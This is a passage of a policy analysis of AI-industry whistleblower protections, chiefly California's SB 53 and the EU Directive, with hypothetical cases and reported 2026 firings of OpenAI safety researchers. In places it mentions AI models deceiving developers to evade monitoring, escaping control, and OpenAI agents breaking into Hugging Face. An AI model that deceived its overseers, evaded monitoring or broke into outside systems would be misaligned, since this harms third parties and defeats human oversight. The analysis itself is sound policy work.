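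It is unclear who asked for the changes. When the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, investigated the late amendments in December 2025, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously.

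The worry about trade secrets seems weak here, because an outside auditor who wrote to the Attorney General would not have been publishing anything. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and within the company, but not leaks to journalists, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained that the bill rewrote the state's "already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". They cited a section of the Labor Code on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither fits the problem well, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is not a workplace hazard, and Sarbanes-Oxley deals with financial misconduct. Anthropic supported the bill and, in its letter to the legislature,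 listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's requirements.

### Who may report, and about what

The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces them in full. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

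Section 1107 defines a **covered employee** as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed.
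4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests that set out to provoke this behaviour don't count.

This list helps to determine who is a covered employee. Section 1107.1 protects reports about risks, so a covered employee does not have to wait for an incident before reporting. The San Francisco Public Press read the list as limiting reports to past incidents and concluded that protection mostly begins after someone has been hurt. Wiener was closer to the text when he told the newspaper that an employee could report "before or after" the harm.

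SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules.

A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of three things:

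- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The crimes in the second item, like the cyberattack, count only if they occur without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes information already publicly available in similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Under section 1107.2, a fall in equity value does not count as property damage, so an employee cannot meet the $1 billion threshold by predicting a stock market crash.

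SB 53's transparency rules cover "frontier models", those above the computing threshold, but its whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models", which include smaller general-purpose systems. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic risk from a smaller model, as long as her employer is a frontier developer.

### Recipients, contracts and notices

A covered employee can report outside the company to the Attorney General or a federal authority. She can also report internally to a person with authority over her, or to another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

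Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law doesn't make clear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, or whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The first ambiguity probably makes little difference, because the federal Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority anyway. The second is more serious, since an engineer who reports to a member of Congress might not be protected. Journalists and independent evaluators are not on the law's list of recipients for protected disclosures.

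A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, and may not retaliate against her for making one. It also may not sign a contract that stops her from reporting ordinary breaches of law. A confidentiality agreement can still protect trade secrets in other settings, but the company can't use it to stop her from reporting to the Attorney General.

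The company must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can post a permanent notice in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to remote workers. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. Luskin, who criticizes much of the law, counts this duty among the law's strengths.

### The anonymous channel

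Only large frontier developers must provide an internal channel. It must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a danger of the kind described above, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The law requires the process to be "reasonable" but leaves the design to the company, which could use an outside reporting tool or build its own.

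The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. The channel must therefore allow communication in both directions without revealing that person's identity.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, this duty does not apply to that person. For example, if the engineer reports that the chief executive ordered the release of a model despite its test results, the company must share her report and its response with the other directors. It does not have to share them with the chief executive, though the text does not expressly forbid it.

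Seoul commitment VI required nothing like SB 53's quarterly report to directors. The report reduces the danger that a compliance department will receive a serious warning and fail to pass it on. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes it as a way for the board to oversee the reporting channel itself. But the law doesn't require directors to act on the report, and it omits SB 1047's requirement to keep records for seven years.

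### What happens after retaliation

A covered employee can sue if the company punishes her for reporting. As in the federal proposals, once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

A covered employee who sues under SB 53 can ask the court for an injunction before the case is over, for instance to stop her dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but the company can still discipline her for something unrelated to the case.

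If a whistleblower wins, the court may make the company pay her reasonable legal fees. Her right to recover lost pay and damages is less certain. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reads the law as limiting relief to injunctions and legal fees. The Institute for Law & AI believes she could get damages. Luskin complains that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and expects companies to litigate the question.

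The text partly supports the Institute's reading, because it adds its remedies to those under all other state laws. Luskin also points out that California courts already recognise claims for dismissals that violate public policy. Still, an engineer deciding whether to report a danger would probably want the statute itself to mention her salary.

### How section 1102.5 protects everyone else

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protected any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency or inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the breach happened. SB 53 leaves these rights intact, expressly including those of employees who are not covered employees, according to the codified text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

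Section 1102.5 matters more now because SB 53 created new laws for AI companies to break. The Institute for Law & AI lists several breaches that any employee could report:

- A large frontier developer does not follow its own published safety framework, or changes it materially without publishing a justification.
- A company makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.
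- It does not report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It releases a new model without the required transparency report.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework rules out releasing a model that exceeds the company's risk threshold, releasing it anyway would now break California law as well as a Seoul pledge. An employee could report the violation under section 1102.5, whether or not they work on safety.

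The company could avoid the breach by changing its framework first. This would be legal, though the company would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which might be embarrassing. SB 53 also excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. An employee who reported such a statement might still be protected, since she needs only reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law.

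Contractors are in a weaker position because section 1102.5 doesn't cover them either. The Institute for Law & AI thinks some who work full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, agree that a good lawyer could make this argument for certain contractors, but they are more worried about outside evaluators. If a company ignores an evaluator's warning, a non-disclosure agreement can stop the evaluator from telling a regulator, because the September amendments removed the protection that would have overridden the agreement.

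### Is the threshold too high?

The most common criticism is that an employee has to predict a disaster of a particular size. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented and notes that New York's general law can cover significant harm to one person.

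Under SB 53, an employee does not have to prove that a disaster would happen. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the danger, and serious injuries count as well as deaths. If her company has also broken one of the law's transparency rules, she can report that violation without estimating casualties.

The law sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties but does not specify how likely a "material" risk has to be. Evaluators might think that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people. That many deaths would exceed the threshold, but the law leaves unclear whether a 2% chance is material. The business groups disliked the same uncertainty from the other side, complaining that "specific and substantial danger" was subjective and asking for a bright line. A lower casualty threshold would help some whistleblowers, but it would still leave the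 required probability undefined.

The single-incident rule creates another gap by leaving out large harms spread across many incidents. A model running without human supervision could defraud thousands of people in unrelated schemes, causing over $1 billion in total losses without any one incident coming close to that amount. The Institute for Law & AI makes the same point about a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times.

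The exclusion of attacks directed by humans may matter even more. In Bullock and Arnold's example of a model released despite its skill at cyberattacks, the main danger may be that criminals will tell it what to attack. If so, that danger may not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The damage in the example, tens of millions of dollars, would also fall well short of the threshold unless many people were hurt. An employee's strongest basis for protection would be to report the company's misleading account of the test results, which might violate the ban on false statements.

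Wiener said that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of a safety practice that might not be illegal. Such protection was new for most private employees in California, but the San Francisco Public Press found similar or broader protections in federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, and in California's health care law. None of the other laws it compared requires whistleblowers to estimate how many people could die.

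### Who is a covered employee?

Nobody knows yet how many people the definition includes. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks that the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

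Limiting the group is reasonable in one respect, since people who assess these risks for a living are likely to make better-informed reports, as the Institute acknowledges. However, a product engineer may be the first to notice that managers have switched off a safeguard. If this breaks no law, she may have to convince a covered colleague to report it.

The notice duty could reduce the uncertainty, because a company has to decide which employees to notify, and many staff will learn whether their employer considers them covered. Someone who receives no notice could still argue that she meets the definition, but few people would want to test that argument after being fired.

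### Two tests and two sizes of penalty

An employee can use the anonymous channel if she honestly believes that there is a serious danger. She is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI calls these standards inconsistent. For example, a covered employee might hear a rumour that a model has evaded its monitoring, believe it and report it anonymously. If managers work out who she is and fire her, she may have used the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1.

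The lower test for using the channel is sensible because a company should want to hear about early suspicions. Anonymity only partly protects the employees who report them, since it can fail, especially in a small team. Legislators could close this gap by protecting every good-faith report an employee makes through the channel.

The penalties are also lopsided. Under California's existing rules, the state can impose up to $10,000 for each instance of retaliation. A large frontier developer faces up to $1 million per violation, a hundred times as much, if it doesn't publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative calls the $10,000 figure insufficient, given that many employees of frontier companies earn medium to high six-figure salaries.

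SB 1047 had already used the same low Labor Code penalty for violations of its whistleblower rules, so the penalty was not one of the late concessions to industry. However, SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek monetary and punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects a lawsuit by the employee to deter companies more than the fine does. That is plausible if courts award substantial damages, but the remedies remain uncertain.

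### Putting the law into practice

As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. That list now looks out of date, since METR (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies governed by SB 53 and similar laws in New York, Illinois and the EU. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern.

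METR's list covers several laws, so it does not establish that all four companies are large frontier developers under SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost certainly meet the revenue threshold. It is harder for an outsider to tell how much computing power each company used, and no official list of large frontier developers appears to exist. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

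SB 53 relies on the Attorney General's existing general whistleblower hotline for telephone reports. The office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, and then refers the matter to the appropriate authority. In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI had suggested that the state create a hotline or office specifically for AI disclosures. According to Ganz and Koch, the Attorney General's office instead announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

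Expertise matters because an official may have to judge whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier company employees by Koch's own AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, so the unanimous result may be weaker evidence than it seems.

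The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company creates a danger without breaking the law. SB 53 therefore protects an engineer who reports such a danger but does not guarantee that anyone can stop the release. The Attorney General may pass the engineer's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. This list does not include the risk to the engineer.

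The Office of Emergency Services has opened a separate portal. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents, and lets companies submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An employee could presumably use it as a member of the public. But section 1107.1 does not name the office as a recipient, so a covered employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to the Attorney General.

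*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi et al., November 2026), called SB 53 a critical first step. It found that California still had important choices to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. It also concluded that the state needed stronger evaluation capacity and had to ensure it received enough information about serious incidents. The report's summary does not discuss whistleblowers, but employees are an obvious source of that information.

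The first official figures should come from an annual report that the Attorney General must send to the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It does not have to count internal reports or disclosures from staff who are not covered. A low number could mean that companies are handling concerns well, or that employees don't know about the law or don't trust it.

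## How far the later rules meet the letter's four demands

People can argue that the Seoul omission did little harm because lawmakers have since filled the gap. One way to check is to compare the later rules with what *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for in June 2024.

In the table, "met" means a text gives current and former employees everything the principle requires. "Partly met" means it gives them only part of that, or covers only some of them. The Code of Practice gets "partly met" for items on its list of examples, which is generous because a signatory doesn't have to follow any particular example.

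| The letter's principle | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice | Whistleblower Directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No gagging over risk, no threat to vested equity | Not met: nothing on contracts or equity | Not met: nothing on non-disparagement agreements | Partly met: contracts cannot block protected reports, but can restrict other criticism | Partly met: contracts cannot block covered employees' reports |
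| 2. A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Not met: no channel required | Partly met: internal channels are an example, with no mention of anonymity | Partly met: channels are compulsory, but each country decides about anonymity | Partly met: anonymous channel at large developers, for covered employees |
| 3. Freedom to raise concerns openly, trade secrets aside | Not met: nothing on criticism by staff | Partly met: challenging decisions inside the company is an example | Partly met: breaches of EU law only, and in public only under conditions | Partly met: authorities and people inside the company only |
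| 4. No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Not met: nothing on retaliation | Not met, on the likelier reading | Partly met: after an authority fails to act, or in an emergency | Not met: no protection for public disclosure |

No text fully meets any of the four principles. The Directive comes closest, although the EU passed it in 2019, five years before the letter.

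The Code's mark on principle 4 is debatable. Its example about retaliation, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers people "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. People don't normally publish information to an authority, so an employee could argue that "publishing" includes going to the press. The more natural reading is that both verbs go with "to competent authorities", and even on the wider reading, the passage would be only an example.

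The signatories wanted all four principles to cover former employees, but the definition of a covered employee in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) mentions only "an employee". A court would have to decide whether someone who has left still counts. The Directive expressly protects people who have left, although a company doesn't have to open its internal channel to them.

All the later rules give much stronger protection to an employee who reports to a regulator than to one who gives an interview to a newspaper. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) does protect some public disclosures. Its time limits for authorities also establish when an employee may conclude that the proper process has failed, which the letter did not specify.

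### The missing independent organisation

In principles 2 and 3, the signatories asked that employees be able to take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization" as well as to the board and regulators. None of the four texts gives employees the right to report to such an organization. SB 53's list of recipients, for example, does not include private evaluators such as METR.

The Directive has a similar gap. A private evaluator is not a public authority, so an employee who approached one in confidence would probably have to meet the conditions for public disclosure, even if she told nobody else. The Directive lets a company, but not an employee, choose a third party such as an expert nonprofit to run the company's internal channel. The third party must follow the same rules on confidentiality and follow-up as an in-house channel.

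Independent organisations do help insiders in practice. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive describes two examples. Third Opinion, a service from Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), lets an insider anonymously put questions to a panel of experts to find out whether a worry is justified, without revealing confidential information. Psst offers an encrypted "Safe" where a person can store a concern and ask to be contacted only if others raise a similar one. But the Directive's protection for "facilitators", who help a whistleblower to report, covers only individuals, not organisations.

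Adding private recipients calls for care. Somebody would have to decide which organisations are competent and secure enough to receive details of, say, a model's skill at cyberattacks, and the letter did not name any. Public authorities already have legal duties of confidentiality. But the signatories also asked for expertise, and a state attorney general's office may have little. The EU's AI Office is a better substitute because it supervises these models, but it is a regulator, and the signatories had asked for a private recipient as well.

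### A safety evaluator in San Francisco

Suppose an employee tests how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon and believes her company published a lower score than she recorded.

She is in a strong position. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. Misreporting test results could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, so she can report a breach of the law without having to estimate how many people might die.

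If her employer is a large frontier developer, she can use its anonymous channel. She can also go to her manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's older whistleblower law also protects reports of lawbreaking to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Retaliation for any of these reports would be unlawful if she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law.

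She could send her report to the AI Office too, but EU law probably would not protect her from being fired in California. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) suggests that American insiders may sometimes qualify for the US securities regulator's protection if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises them to see a lawyer first.

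Her position would be weaker if the company had misled only its own board. SB 53 does not specify who must receive a false statement, so it is unclear whether a statement made internally counts. Her position would also be weaker if she worked for an outside evaluation firm. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation.

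### A contractor who finds a dangerous capability

If a freelance tester discovers that an unreleased model can break into the software that controls power stations, his protection for reporting it depends mostly on where he works.

California's SB 53 does not require a company to let a contractor use its anonymous channel, although OpenAI's policy accepts reports from contractors. He can write to the Attorney General or the AI Office, but the company could probably cancel his contract for doing so without breaking SB 53 or the state's older law. It might also accuse him of breaching a confidentiality agreement. His best option would be to argue that he was really an employee, but it is uncertain whether that would succeed.

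In the EU, the Directive covers him, and ending his contract early because of a protected report would count as retaliation. The protection extends to a business the whistleblower owns, which matters to a freelancer who invoices through his own company. The developer may limit its internal channel to its own workers, but he can report to a national authority or the AI Office. According to Pingen, the AI Office should tell him within fourteen working days whether it can handle his case.

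However, a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach, so he needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the AI Act or is very likely to, for example because it plans to release the model without dealing with the risk. If the company uses the model only internally, Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether his report would qualify.

It is also uncertain whether he is protected if he lives in Berlin but California law governs his contract. Koivula and Koch write that a person based in the EU is still covered, while AIWI limits the protection to people whose contracts come under EU law. He would be wise to get legal advice before he sends anything.

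### A product engineer and a lawful release

A product engineer in California fears that a new AI medical assistant could seriously injure 30 people by giving them the wrong doses. The release breaks no law.

She probably isn't a covered employee, since her job is to build the product, not to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Even if she were, SB 53 would not cover this danger. Thirty injuries are too few to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and bad medical advice is not one of the kinds of model behaviour the definition includes.

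California's older law does not help her, because it covers only reports of lawbreaking. She can tell her manager, use whatever channel her company offers, or write to the Attorney General, but neither state law would forbid the company to fire her for it. She might argue that the dismissal violated public policy, though it is hard to predict whether a court would agree when the release was legal. In New York, the general whistleblower law would probably protect her.

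Moving to Paris might also help. The French Parliament's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) goes further than the Directive by covering information about a threat or harm to the general interest. That could include 30 serious injuries, but it isn't certain. According to Lexplicite's *Statut de lanceur d'alerte* (2024), a French legal commentary, an employee who claims whistleblower status has to specify what offence might be involved. She doesn't have to prove it, but breaches of the company's own rules are not enough.

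### An employee in Paris who wants to go public

An employee in Paris told her company five months ago that it had released a model without properly assessing its risks. Nothing happened, and she now wants to talk to a newspaper.

She should probably wait. The Directive's main route to public disclosure requires an earlier report to an authority, and she has reported only internally. Koivula and Koch describe an unanswered internal report as enough in their guide, but the Directive's text does not support that. Unless an exception applies, she could lose the Directive's protection by going to the newspaper now, and any other defence would have to come from French rules on freedom of expression.

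If the model is already helping people attack hospitals, she may well qualify for the imminent-danger exception. She might also qualify for an exception if she had reasonable grounds to think the company would destroy the evidence before an authority could act. But her company's silence alone does not show that an authority would ignore her too.

She can still report to a French authority or to the AI Office. Among French authorities, Koivula and Koch recommend the Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that supports whistleblowers and redirects cases outside its remit. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as those who report to national authorities, so retaliation would be unlawful in either case. Her report should name the AI Act rule she thinks the company broke, not only the company's own safety framework.

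It is less clear whether she could go public if the AI Office failed to act. The Directive's time limits are in its rules for companies and national authorities, and those rules do not mention EU bodies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended an AI Office channel with the same rights as national ones, including "public disclosure options", which suggests they did not think the law already guaranteed those rights. Reporting to both the AI Office and a national authority would be safer.

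If nobody takes appropriate action within the time limit, she can go to the newspaper. She may even reveal trade secrets if she has reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to expose the breach. This right to go public is the closest any of the four texts comes to the letter's fourth principle. But she would need to check the French rules first, because countries have implemented it differently. Koivula and Koch also cite a 2024 European Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' protection against retaliation.

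### What each side can claim

Defenders of the Seoul text can point out that the evaluator in San Francisco can now take her employer to court, which no voluntary pledge would have allowed. They can also argue that the letter sets a demanding standard. Lawmakers had reasons to reject a broad right to publish confidential information, so some of the "not met" marks in the last row may reflect a sensible choice.

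The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) highlights Anthropic's decision to give up non-disparagement clauses. That decision also went further than the law on part of the first principle, because neither SB 53 nor the Directive bans such clauses outright.

Critics can reply that most of the progress came from legislators and took time. SB 53 took effect more than 19 months after the companies signed the Seoul commitments, and the Directive did not fully cover the AI Act until more than 26 months after the signing. A promise in the Seoul text could have applied from the first day. The Code of Practice, the most similar of the three later texts to a voluntary pledge, also has the weakest marks.

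The critics' best examples are the contractor and the product engineer in California. Neither wants to publish anything, so the usual worry about leaks does not explain why the company is allowed to fire them for writing to the Attorney General.

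## Whether reporting channels and protections work in practice

A safety evaluator at a large AI company in California can now report concerns through an anonymous channel, and the law forbids her employer from punishing her for it. The channel and the law help her only if she trusts the channel and the company can't find another reason to dismiss her. AI companies have published almost no figures on either point. The available evidence is a handful of disputes, most of them at OpenAI, and a larger body of research on corporate fraud.

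### The October dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

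That day, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and described a pattern of misconduct, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported. On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

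Press reports suggest what OpenAI may have had in mind. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had examined the Hugging Face break-in with METR.

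The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

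Balesni had also worked with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' joint letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email, not that she had leaked information. She said she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it.

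The three published their four-page letter on 8 October. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring Astra, OpenAI's latest model. They feared the company would use their dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's access, and said current employees were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to bring in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the firings.

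Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have passed on something he shouldn't have. People who worry about hackers often use disappearing messages, which are also a good way to leave no record of a leak. OpenAI may have honest reasons for keeping the details private, since a full explanation might reveal the information it wanted to protect. But without those details, nobody outside the company can test its account, and employees can't tell which conversations would put them at risk of the same fate.

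### Whether SB 53 would cover the researchers

Probably not, at least for anything they told METR or Redwood Research, because neither is on SB 53's list of recipients.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, made the same point about California law in general. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three, because he didn't know what they had shared or with whom.

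OpenAI had invited METR in, but that doesn't obviously change the legal answer. The invitation might help Korbak show that he had followed company policy, but it would not make METR a public authority.

The researchers might have a better argument if they had raised the same worries inside OpenAI. Koch reports that Balesni says he worked with executives and the board on keeping AI reasoning comprehensible. If he told someone with authority over him that a loss of monitoring created a catastrophic risk, and had reasonable cause to believe it, SB 53 could protect that report, though it would not protect ordinary disagreement about research priorities. He would also have to show that the report contributed to his dismissal. The October letter can't have caused the dismissals because the three wrote it afterwards.

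None of the three appears to have sued by the end of October, and no authority has announced an inquiry into the dismissals. California's Attorney General had subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened its own investigation, but Nolan describes these as inquiries into cybersecurity incidents and AI safety practices.

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked more direct questions in a letter to Sam Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the 13 November deadline or at all, and a letter from members of the minority party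 can't compel it to.

### A warning that reached the executives

The same letter describes an episode that may be better evidence of how internal channels work than the dismissals are. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that slowing the tests down would put the release schedule at risk. Constantin reports that the lawmakers took this account from the New York Times and added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

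If this account is right, the employees did what they should under a whistleblowing policy. They noticed a weakness and reported it in good time to people with the power to fix it. There is no report that anyone punished them, so neither a stronger ban on retaliation nor an anonymous hotline would have made a difference.

OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident with its new monitoring tools, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees, since it suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to intervene. But a replay is an easier test than a live one because the engineers who build the tools already know what went wrong.

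SB 53 might have helped a little here. If the employees had used the anonymous channel it requires to report a concern serious enough to qualify, the company would have had to show the report to its directors within the quarter. A director might have asked why the tests could not wait.

### The executive who opposed a launch

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a product launch weeks earlier. The product was an "adult mode", according to the Wall Street Journal's headline. She had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, see the dismissal as part of a pattern that began with the 2024 exit agreements, though they accept that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

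The timing is suspicious but not strong evidence of retaliation. Safety executives regularly raise objections as part of their job, so OpenAI could have dismissed her at almost any time and it would have been soon after an objection. But a discrimination complaint can be sincere and still give managers a welcome chance to remove someone who has been slowing them down.

Her case also shows how narrow the new law is. SB 53 had just taken effect, but harm to children from sexual content is not one of the catastrophic risks it covers. She would probably need to show that she had reported a breach of some other law, or rely on California's general rule against dismissals that violate public policy.

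### Why retaliation is hard to see from outside

Deciding whether a dismissal was retaliation requires working out what the company would have done if the employee had not raised a concern. Outsiders never observe this. The closest evidence is how the company treated other employees who behaved the same way but raised no concern, and those records are in the company's personnel files.

How Wang's dismissal looks depends on how OpenAI treated similar cases. If ten other employees had accidentally opened an executive's email over the past few years and each had received a warning, firing Wang, who had worked on safety, would look suspicious. If OpenAI had fired all ten, her dismissal would look like routine discipline. The public doesn't know how many such employees there were, if any.

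Safety researchers are especially vulnerable to being fired on a pretext because they handle sensitive information every day, often with outsiders, and many will have broken some rule at some point. A company that wanted to get rid of one could search her messages until it found a real violation, and its public statement about the firing could then be entirely accurate.

The burden-shifting rules in SB 53 and the federal proposals are meant for cases like these. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to justify the dismissal from its own records. If those records are sparse or inconsistent, the company loses, whereas under the usual rules for employment disputes the lack of clear evidence would count against her.

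The 2022 California Supreme Court case *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* shows the difference. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers hadn't ordered, so that PPG could avoid buying it back from the shop. Lawson made two anonymous reports to the company's ethics hotline and also confronted the supervisor. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. It later fired Lawson for poor performance.

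PPG said it dismissed Lawson for poor sales, and a federal trial judge ruled for the company because Lawson could not show that this reason was a pretext. California's high court held that the state's whistleblower law does not require employees to prove pretext. Even if poor sales were a real reason for the dismissal, Lawson could win if his reports were another reason, unless PPG proved that it would have dismissed him for poor sales alone. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

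The burden-of-proof rule helps only employees whose cases reach the question of whether their report caused the retaliation. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has a similar rule for employees who report financial misconduct. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Many lost on preliminary legal points, such as whether the law covered their employer or the kind of misconduct they had reported.

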